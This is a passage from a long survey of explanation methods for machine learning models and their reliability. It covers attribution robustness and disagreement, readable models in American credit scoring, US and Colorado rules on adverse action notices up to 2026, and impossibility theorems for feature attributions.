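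Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced the same maps for both networks, but multiplying the gradient by the input did not. With integrated gradients, the maps differed if the baseline was all zeros and matched if it was the darkest value in the data. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pictures by a chequered pattern instead of a single number, the maps changed with either baseline and showed the pattern.

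A good defence of integrated gradients is that the meaning of the baseline has changed. Zero means no time in the job in the lender's original records but ten years in the new ones, so an analyst who leaves the baseline at zero changes the person the applicant is compared with. If the analyst recodes the baseline too, it becomes −10, and the attribution is 2 × (−7 + 10) = 6, as before. The experiment shows that analysts can't safely choose a baseline without knowing what its numbers stand for, which is easier to know for years in a job than for pixels.

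Guided backpropagation passed this test but had failed an earlier one in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights, so passing one test is weak evidence that a method is faithful.

### Small changes to the input

If two applicants are almost identical and get the same result, they might expect the same reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far explanations fall short of this:

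$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

E(x) is the list of attributions for case x. The computer searches the cases within a small distance ε of x for the one whose explanation differs most from E(x) relative to its distance from x, and L is that ratio. A high L means that a tiny change in the case can produce a large change in the explanation. No particular value counts as a failure, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing methods.

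In an example with only two inputs, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring cases. On handwritten digits, all the methods gave noticeably different maps after slight changes to the images, and LIME was affected most. The researchers also altered a photograph of a bull mastiff almost imperceptibly. The network's probability for the correct breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked very different.

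*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) tested 512 photographs that a network had labelled correctly. The researchers made each pixel slightly brighter or darker at random and compared the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. On average, fewer than 30% of these pixels were the same for each of the three explanation methods, plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

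That figure overstates the visible effect of random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the overall shape of the maps did not change substantially, although small areas within them did. Changes designed to disturb the maps had a much larger effect. In a photograph of a lorry, they moved the most important area to a cloud above the lorry without changing the label. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

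Unstable explanations can still be faithful. In the earlier model where an applicant's score stops rising after a year in her job, the gradient is 1 after eleven months and 0 after thirteen, and both values are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise argue that their saliency maps correctly measured the network's sensitivity before and after each change, and that the network itself was fragile.

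Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer who wants to trace an output back to its inputs may need to see every quirk of the model. Someone who wants to understand the subject the model describes needs to know which factors matter consistently across similar cases. An applicant deciding what to change before she reapplies is closer to the second person, because her circumstances will have changed slightly by then.

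Some methods are more stable than others. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how quickly the explanations from SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME can change between similar cases. But a stable explanation is not necessarily accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on two types of simple model whose correct attributions could be calculated. LIME was the least stable of the three but the most accurate.

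### Finding a model that has learned the wrong thing

Engineers often want explanations to catch a model that relies on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. One network for detecting hip fractures, for instance, relied on which type of scanner had taken the X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) note that earlier studies, including one that Adebayo led in 2020, found that some explanation methods could reveal such cues. But the experimenters in those studies knew in advance which cue to look for.

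In the 2022 experiments, researchers studied what happens when the user does not know which cue a network relies on. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class so that a network could learn to recognise the class by that cue alone. To check whether it had, they added the cue to clean images that the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as contaminated if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

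The researchers had planted the cues themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation should show. When an image contained a tag or stripes, feature attributions could reveal that a contaminated network relied on them. The attributions were less effective with the blurred background. An engineer who doesn't know about the cue may look only at images without it, and on those images the methods could not reliably distinguish contaminated networks from normal ones. The methods also gave false alarms, marking a cue as important to a network that did not use it.

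Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues but not others. No explanation helped the unwarned participants detect the problem. Only one method helped those who were warned, and only when the cues were visible. That method measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user specifies, so the user has to suspect the cue already.

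This helps explain why LIME did so well in its inventors' experiment with wolves and huskies. Snow is easy to see, and the explanations helped the students confirm a suspicion many of them already had.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute how Adebayo and colleagues scored the methods. In their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues judged feature attributions by the visual similarity between maps from contaminated and normal networks, and high similarity counted against a method. Cardozo and colleagues applied this measure to artificial maps. Maps designed to be ideal scored 0.991 and maps of pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one.

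They proposed a different test. For each of three cues, they trained 100 contaminated networks and 100 normal ones on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate program to distinguish the two kinds, using explanations from 70 networks of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. Guessing would have been right half the time. With saliency maps, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue. With lists of influential training images, it was right 80% to 89% of the time. The explanations therefore contained information about the cue, but often in a form that people could not see.

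This is a good argument for building better tools on top of existing explanations, but an auditor could not easily use the test as it stands. The program was trained on dozens of networks with the same cue it later had to detect, while an auditor usually has only one suspect model. Several of the researchers also worked for Tenyks, a company with an interest in the subject.

The results for images may not carry over to credit. A credit model's inputs have names, so a faithful attribution could list "hour of application" and an alert reader would notice it. But if the model has learned a pattern across many ordinary inputs, no single entry in the list will look odd. That case is more like the blurred background, which the methods handled badly.

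Other user studies were also discouraging. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists did not understand the leading methods well and could not use them effectively to debug models. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and others in which saliency maps helped people with image tasks no more than seeing similar images from the training data did.

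According to Krishna and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. An organisation that replaces a complex model with a readable one will have a faithful explanation, but its staff may still overlook the errors it makes visible.

Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that an explanation can be useful without being fully reliable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which came partly from the software company Arthur, treats explanations as one signal among other ways of debugging and checking a model. This is reasonable for engineers, who can test an explanation in a way that a refused applicant cannot. If a map suggests that a network relies on a hospital tag, an engineer can cover the tag and see whether the prediction changes, so a false lead wastes only some of her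 time.

### What people do when methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, and looked instead at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result.

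The researchers turned these answers into measures of agreement. Suppose two methods explain why a lender refused an applicant, and each lists the four most important inputs. A minus sign means the input counted against her.

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment history (−) | Payment history (−) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Debt (−) |
| 3 | Debt (−) | Income (+) |
| 4 | Changes of address (−) | Age of oldest account (−) |

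Three of the four inputs appear on both lists, so *feature agreement* is 3/4. Only payment history is in the same position on both, so *rank agreement* is 1/4. Payment history and debt have the same sign on both lists, so *sign agreement* is 2/4. *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign, and is 1/4. Two other measures compare how the methods order a set of inputs that the user chooses, for example whether both rank salary above credit score.

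In an adverse action notice, a lender using method A would tell this applicant that her income was too low, while method B indicates that her income helped her.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. One data set covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs for each. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the inputs one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Too little sampling does not explain this, because the researchers used all 128 combinations of the seven inputs, which gives exact Shapley values, and ran the other sampling methods until their results settled.

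The methods generally disagreed more about a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty inputs each. They disagreed severely about a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when they scored whole regions of an image, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

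Disagreement alone does not prove that either method is unfaithful, because the two may measure different things. Methods can also agree without being faithful. Integrated gradients consistently agreed with the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input, but the two calculations are so similar that they could easily share a fault. In practice, someone who needs a single list of reasons has to choose between methods that disagree.

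To see how people choose between explanations, the researchers showed pairs of explanations for the defendant data to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. When participants thought that two explanations disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME or SHAP suited data in tables.

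Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model. The other reasons given for choosing a method concern its reputation and do not involve checking it against the model. Fourteen participants had met disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were. The paper's often quoted finding that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do refers to twelve of these fourteen people.

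A legal duty cannot be why these participants accepted explanations without testing them, because they were not writing notices for a regulator. The lack of an accepted test is a simpler reason. A company that owes an applicant reasons also lacks such a test, and it has an interest in which reasons she receives. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that whoever supplies an explanation can deliberately make a biased model look harmless.

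### Measuring faithfulness in 2026

A ranking of current methods would need an agreed measure of faithfulness, and researchers still use several. One, called infidelity, checks whether the attributions correctly predict how the model's output will change:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here φ is the list of attributions, s is the model's score, and I is a random change to the input x. The formula compares the change in score that the attributions predict with the change that actually occurs, and a lower result is better. The two tests that conflicted for the invented lender are called comprehensiveness, which removes the stated reason, and sufficiency, which keeps only that reason. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from either test. A method's place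 in a benchmark therefore depends partly on which measure the benchmark's designers picked.

Retraining a model can also change how its explanations score. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, studied a language model that predicts which human rights articles are at issue in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. They added a training step meant to reduce stereotyping. The model was no fairer afterwards and its accuracy was unchanged, but its SHAP explanations scored worse on sufficiency in all five training runs. The scores worsened in the same way when they shuffled the word pairs used in the new step so that it no longer targeted stereotypes. The study covered only one model and one collection of cases, but it suggests that companies should retest explanations after retraining a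 model, even if its accuracy has not changed.

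## American lending and the case for readable models, 2018 to 2026

Some researchers responded to these failures by looking for better post-hoc methods. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued instead that organisations should stop using such methods for high-stakes decisions and build readable models. American lending is a good test of her argument because lenders must give refused applicants accurate reasons but may choose any model.

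### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a complex model cannot be completely faithful. If it reproduced everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She adds that readable models are often just as accurate as complex ones when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or the number of late payments. When they are, an organisation gains nothing by using a complex model with an unreliable explanation instead.

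Rudin's claim about faithfulness depends on defining an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of what the complex model does. If the separate model agrees with the complex one on 90% of applicants, its explanations are wrong for the other 10%, and people who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust any of them. A lender can find these mismatches by running both models on the same applicant. But even when the outputs match, the two models may have used different inputs. For example, the analyst who blamed the invented lender's refusals on low income had also matched most of those refusals.

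An explanation that claims less can be true, like the hypothetical lender's statement that it would have accepted its applicant at noon. Rudin also objects to explanations that leave out too much, and this one leaves out the two house moves. Her argument shows that any explanation simpler than the model must omit something, but not that it must be false. The omission may not matter to an applicant who wants one way to get the loan, but it matters a great deal to a regulator checking the model.

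Rudin also has practical objections to complex models, mostly drawn from COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it. The tool also needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error in a defendant's record is

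$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

With three facts, it would be about 3%. This is a good reason to use fewer inputs, but not necessarily to use a readable model, since a scorecard with 130 entries would have the same problem.

According to Rudin, a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. She doubts that any company could make money from it, because customers who can read the rules have no reason to pay for each prediction. She thinks only policy could solve this problem.

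### Whether readable models are accurate enough

Many researchers assumed that readable models had to be less accurate. Rudin criticises the graph that DARPA used to illustrate this trade-off, because its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

Her own counterexample comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading their models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. In the end, their most accurate models were simple and used a few meaningful inputs.

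In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which used about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit. Entrants had to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments and explain the predictions. Rudin's team entered a readable model that groups related inputs, scores each group, and combines the scores into an overall risk. The team reported that the model was about as accurate as neural networks.

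This result supports Rudin's argument in lending, but it comes from her own team and a single data set. FICO had already turned the applicants' credit histories into a small number of meaningful columns, and Rudin limits her claim about tables to data of this kind. If a column is itself the output of a complex model, such as a credit bureau's score, people can read the final calculation but not everything that went into it.

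Later studies have often compared complex models with each other. In *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Tabular Data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found that large sets of decision trees beat deep networks on medium-sized tables. Lenders therefore may not need deep networks for such data, but a large set of trees is not readable either. A test of Rudin's claim has to include a readable model that someone has tried hard to make accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for practitioners, claims that most people who use machine learning never try to build one.

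Even a small loss of accuracy could matter to a large lender. If it processes 100,000 applications, lowering accuracy by one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong predictions, some about people who would have repaid. A lender can weigh this loss against the benefits of a readable model only by building one and measuring the difference.

Rudin's argument is weaker for images and text. She accepts that deep networks brought major gains in image recognition, but thinks researchers can make them somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, for example by having a network compare a new case with known ones. Such a network is easier to follow than an ordinary one, but nobody could step through its whole calculation as they could a scorecard's. No known points table can do what a large language model does with text. In credit, this limits her argument only where lenders have begun to use images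 or text.

People can also misread a readable model or, as some user studies found, overlook its mistakes. The lender must still choose a baseline before it can name the main reasons for a refusal, and it can still send a vague notice, as Sara Higgins's retailer did with its scorecard. Rudin's proposal would make the true reasons available, but the lender would still decide how much to tell the applicant.

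### How explanation tools performed on credit models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested post-hoc tools on models resembling those that lenders use. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, carried out the study with two Stanford professors. Its funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, which have ties to the lending industry.

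The researchers used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of American consumers. They trained a logistic regression (a conventional model that adds up weighted inputs), a small neural network, a large set of decision trees, and a large neural network with hundreds of inputs. Seven software companies, including Fiddler, Arthur and Zest AI, took part with their own tools, and the researchers added open-source ones, including LIME and SHAP.

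For adverse action notices, each tool had to name the inputs behind individual refusals. Nobody knew the correct answers, so the researchers compared the inputs a tool named with random inputs and with closely correlated ones. In one test, they found other applicants similar on the named inputs and checked whether the model tended to refuse them too. In another, they changed the named inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far her predicted risk of default fell.

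These two tests can disagree. In the earlier example, the model approves everyone with a bank account and ignores debit cards, but every applicant has either both or neither. For an applicant who has neither, the tests would give these results:

| Stated reason | Does the model refuse others with the same problem? | Does fixing the problem change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| No bank account | Yes, all of them | Yes |
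| No debit card | Yes, all of them | No |

The lack of a card passes the test of similar applicants only because nobody without a card has an account. A lender that must report the factors its model used therefore needs the test that changes the input. Like interventional SHAP, that test has the weakness that it may run the model on applicants unlike any real ones.

Some tools did well on both tests, for simple and complex models alike, while others did no better than picking correlated or even random inputs. The bad tools also had trouble with simple models, so complexity alone does not explain their failures. But the gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, so choosing a bad tool is riskier for a lender that uses a complex model. The researchers concealed which company's tool produced which results, so lenders can't use the study to choose a product.

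The study also found more agreement between explanation methods than Krishna and colleagues had. Tools that did well on the tests mostly agreed, and most of their disagreements on complex models disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, one tool might list mortgage payments that were 30 days late as a reason and another might list payments that were 60 days late, but both are forms of mortgage delinquency.

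Grouping makes the reasons more reliable but also less specific. Lenders already do something similar when they translate a model's inputs into the standard phrases, called reason codes, that appear in notices. Blattner and colleagues point out that this may compress information about hundreds or thousands of inputs into four reasons. They couldn't test that step because the data provider required them to hide the names of some inputs. A lender could therefore use a tool that passed every test and still send an applicant a misleading notice.

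The researchers also asked whether a refused applicant could qualify within a year by changing the named inputs. Even with the best tools, changing only a few inputs was unlikely to be enough, but improving a broader group of related inputs could plausibly lead to approval.

These findings are the best evidence so far in favour of post-hoc tools in credit. They show that choosing and testing a tool carefully matters, but a tool can beat random or correlated inputs without finding the most important ones. The models were also less refined than those in commercial use, and the study did not test whether a readable model would have been better.

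Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) disagrees with Rudin and argues against what the company calls "so-called 'interpretable' models". Yet Zest AI, which sells software for complex credit models, also warns lenders that inferior explanation methods can produce inaccurate notices, and it distinguishes its own methods from "problematic" post-hoc ones. The paper is weaker evidence than the FinRegLab study because the company has a product to sell and tested the accuracy of its explanations in its own experiment.

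Blattner and colleagues also report that many lenders had avoided machine learning, or used it in limited forms, because they were unsure whether they could meet regulators' expectations. Some restricted their models so that, for example, predicted risk could only rise as the number of late payments rose. American law therefore seems to have encouraged simpler models without requiring them, as well as creating demand for explanation tools. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the notice requirements, because lenders also had to follow rules on discrimination and on managing model risk.

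### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circulars

In 2020, officials at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a statement emphasising the notice rule's flexibility for lenders that used machine learning, including that they did not have to explain how a factor had affected a decision. The CFPB took a firmer line in May 2022, stating in Circular 2022-03 that lenders owed applicants specific reasons whatever technology they used, even if they did not understand their own models well enough to find those reasons.

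According to Blattner and colleagues, the 2022 circular also reminded companies that they must "validate the accuracy" of post-hoc explanation methods that only approximate a complex model, but it did not specify how. Researchers had no agreed measure of how faithful an explanation was to the model, so a lender could choose a test that its tool was likely to pass.

In September 2023 the CFPB released Circular 2023-03, about the sample form that lists common reasons for refusal. In the version printed in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) explained that a lender cannot tick the closest reason on the list if that reason is inaccurate. The Federal Reserve Board gave a similar warning in 1983, but the CFPB was concerned with new kinds of data, including data from monitoring consumers, that applicants would not expect a lender to use.

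The CFPB considered that a lender whose model refused an applicant because of her profession probably could not give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if the lender believed that her profession affected her future earnings. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she had bought.

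The shopping example resembled a real case. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the credit card company CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit partly because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. A customer would probably find "purchasing history" a more reasonable explanation than "you went to a nightclub", but she would learn what had happened only from the second.

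Both circulars appear in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, which gives 12 May 2025 as the date of withdrawal. The Bureau withdrew dozens of other documents on the same day, on subjects ranging from overdraft fees to medical debt, so the decision was not specifically about explaining AI. The circulars had also been only statements of policy, which explained existing law and imposed no requirements on lenders. The law they described did not change:

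| Rule or guidance | Where it comes from | After 12 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A refused applicant is entitled to specific reasons | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Still in force |
| The reasons must be the principal ones | Regulation B | Still in force |
| They must accurately describe the factors the lender used | Official commentary | Still in effect |
| Ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough | Regulation B (appendix on sample forms) | Still in force |
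| Companies should validate explanations that approximate a model | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn |
| Examples about professions and shopping | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn |

A lender that sends inaccurate reasons still breaks the law, and applicants can still sue. Lenders lost the CFPB's advice on applying the duty to complex models, including its warning about post-hoc explanations. By withdrawing it, the CFPB may also have made enforcement less likely. Checking that would require comparing the number of cases or inspections about notices before and after 2025.

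### Notices and discrimination after April 2026

In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule amending Regulation B. A guide in the National Law Review identifies three core changes. The rule removes liability for disparate impact, which arises when a seemingly neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the duty to give reasons.

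The amendment does affect what an applicant can do with those reasons. Suppose a notice lists "length of residence", and she suspects that this factor disproportionately excludes people of her national origin. Under the old regulation, she could have used the notice to begin a claim based on the policy's effects, although she would have needed data on many other applicants to prove it. The new commentary covers a neutral factor only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm people because of a protected characteristic. The notice would not show that intention.

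The amendment therefore weakens one of the notice's two original purposes, discouraging discrimination, but does not affect the other, educating applicants. An applicant who suspects that the lender treated her differently on purpose can still use a notice as a starting point. The CFPB's view of disparate impact is its interpretation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a court could disagree.

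By ending Regulation B's coverage of disparate impact, the amendment also removes one legal reason for lenders to use explanation tools. Lenders had used them to find the inputs that contributed most to differences between groups, and then removed or changed those inputs. In tests by Blattner and colleagues, removing a few such inputs made the models only slightly fairer and significantly less accurate. Methods that searched automatically for a fairer model worked better.

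PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November warning from the Federal Reserve that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. PYMNTS adds that a refused applicant's rights depend partly on how the lender obtained her rental history. If it came from a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report, a duty that dates to 1970. Knowing the company would help her find an error in the record, but would not show whether the lender was using the record as a proxy. An examiner with access to the model and to other applicants' data could check. PYMNTS also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

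### Colorado's rules on reasons

In May 2026 Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which extends duties of this kind to jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services, as well as credit. It replaces a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

If software materially influences a decision against someone, the organisation must send her, within thirty days, a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also tell her how to find out which types of data the software used, and how to correct mistakes or ask for a human review. The Act itself does not require the organisation to give reasons for the decision, and it leaves the details of these disclosures to rules made by the state's attorney general.

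The attorney general's August draft rules did require specific principal reasons and would not accept a reference to "internal standards or policies", according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Regulation B also rejects such references. The National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that a revised draft in October would also require an organisation to disclose any score or inference it had used and the data behind it, and to identify any factor that automatically disqualified the person.

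If a refused applicant received her score and the data behind it, she could find mistakes, such as a debt that is not hers, without understanding the model. But she could not tell from these alone whether the stated reasons accurately described what the model computed. The Act also protects trade secrets, although an organisation that withholds information for this reason must tell her.

The October draft also addressed organisations that have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. If the employee has seen the software's output and makes a matching decision, the software would be presumed to have materially influenced that decision unless the organisation proved otherwise. Under a strict reading of the GDPR, the same approval could take the decision outside the rules on automated decisions.

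The Act also requires that the person reviewing a contested decision have access to enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output. Reviewers must consider the relevant evidence rather than simply accept that output, and they have the power to overturn the decision. An unfaithful explanation of those factors could still mislead them, but unlike the applicant, they can compare it with other evidence and act on what they find. Organisations have to offer a review only where it is "commercially reasonable".

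Colorado adopted its final rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules cover decisions about existing loans and set out when an organisation can refuse a human review. Both public drafts required principal reasons, so the final rules probably do too. Moore & Van Allen warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay enforcement or block the Act.

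Under the Act, lenders need not send a second notice if their federal adverse action notice also meets Colorado's requirements. A standard notice with four short reasons would not meet the October draft's requirements, because it need not include the lender's own score or the data behind it. If the final rules keep these requirements, lenders in Colorado will have to tell refused applicants more than federal law requires.

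## Mathematical limits on explaining complex models, 2020 to 2026

The tests on credit models showed that some explanation tools work much better than others. But from 2020, researchers also began to prove that certain kinds of explanation cannot do certain jobs, however good the tool is. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the question and what the person asking already knows.

### What a Shapley value measures

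SHAP has a stronger mathematical basis than most methods, because only the Shapley formula has the three properties that Lundberg and Lee wanted. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues questioned whether the formula suits the task. Using it as an explanation assumes that inputs resemble the players of a game and that an input's share is what people mean by its importance. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the game does not match the proposed uses of its results, and advised against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

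The earlier example of a lender that requires both a steady job and a clean payment record shows the difficulty. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who has a clean record but no steady job. If the calculation includes her record first, the expected output rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and including her job status then lowers it to 0. If it includes her job status first, the expected output falls from 1/4 to 0, and including her record then changes nothing. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns −3/8 to her job status and +1/8 to her record, although the lender would have refused her whatever her record.

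*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the output. Here the missing job alone guarantees the output, so the record is irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant input can have a non-zero share, as the record does here, and that a relevant input can have a share of zero. The *Refutation* proves that irrelevant inputs can rank above relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

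These results concern exact Shapley values, so more computing power would not help. They depend, however, on one definition of relevance. The 1/8 correctly measures how much a clean record helps when the applicant's job status is unknown, which may be useful to someone, but the applicant cannot learn from it which facts decided her case.

### Stable explanations and usable advice

Researchers had criticised explanations for changing sharply between nearly identical cases. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proved that keeping explanations stable across such cases can conflict with giving people advice they can act on.

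They assume that a person can change her data x by at most a distance δ, and that she is satisfied if the change brings her a benefit u of at least τ, such as an acceptance. An attribution φ is "recourse sensitive" if, whenever such a change exists, φ points towards one:

$$\varphi_f(x) = \alpha\,(y - x), \quad \alpha > 0, \quad \|y - x\| \le \delta, \quad u_f(x,y) \ge \tau$$

Here y is the changed data. This requirement is lenient because the attribution only has to give a direction that works, not the distance. The theorem states that for any such measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model f for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. A continuous method's explanations never jump between neighbouring cases. The theorem excludes trivial situations, such as those in which a person can never benefit.

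One example came from van Erven's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. A program accepts a photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Suppose the difference has to be at least 20 points in either direction, and the applicant can change it by up to 30. If her background is 15 points darker than she is, she has to darken it, because lightening it by 30 would leave it only 15 points lighter. If it is 15 points lighter, she has to lighten it further. An explanation that changes gradually between these two cases has to recommend no change at some point. But if the difference is 10 points or less, a change in either direction could get the photograph accepted.

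Earlier researchers had proved that SmoothGrad's explanations change gradually, so those explanations must sometimes fail to give usable advice. A counterfactual explanation that finds the nearest acceptable case always gives usable advice, but that advice must switch abruptly at some point, for example from "darken" to "lighten". Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability first when an explanation is meant to help people change a decision.

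The theorem guarantees only that some problematic models exist, but the same conflict arises wherever some people must move one way, others must move the opposite way, and those between them can do either. Fokkema and colleagues expect this in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks. They also prove that the conflict disappears if the set of accepted cases is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted cases stays inside the set. A linear model with a cut-off has this property. For other models, they suggest reporting several directions that work instead of one, much as Wachter and colleagues had proposed giving people several counterfactuals.

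### Attributions that are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a person can infer from an attribution about a model's behaviour near her own case. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, covers methods with two properties that SHAP and integrated gradients both have.

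The first is completeness, which integrated gradients was designed to have. For a baseline of many cases, the difference is measured from their average output:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

In this formula, f is the model, x is the applicant, μ is the baseline and Φⱼ is the attribution for input j. A method is linear if it treats inputs separately whenever the model does. If the model only adds up separate functions of each input, then each input's attribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole model:

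$$f(x) = \sum_j f^{(j)}(x_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = \Phi\bigl(f^{(j)},\mu_j,x_j\bigr)$$

Suppose a model uses only income. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If she scores 0.5 and the average is 0.6, income's attribution is −0.1. A small pay rise could raise her score in one model with these scores but lower it in another, where high scores at other incomes bring the average up to 0.6. The attribution is the same in both models, so it cannot tell her whether to look for a better-paid job.

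Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone has to decide from an attribution which of two behaviours a model has near the applicant, for example whether a higher income raises or lowers her score. Specificity (Spec) is the guaranteed chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity (Sens) is the guaranteed chance of recognising the second. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its results,

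$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has a chance of 0.5 in each case, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include cases outside the range that the question is about, and the set of possible models must include ones that behave in the chosen way near the applicant and follow a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can meet the second assumption. The proof changes the model only away from the applicant, which can give the average, and therefore the attribution, any desired value.

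Linear models are not rich enough in this sense, and the same methods reveal the direction of an effect in them. A plain gradient also gives the correct answer for a small enough change, because it depends only on the model's behaviour near the input.

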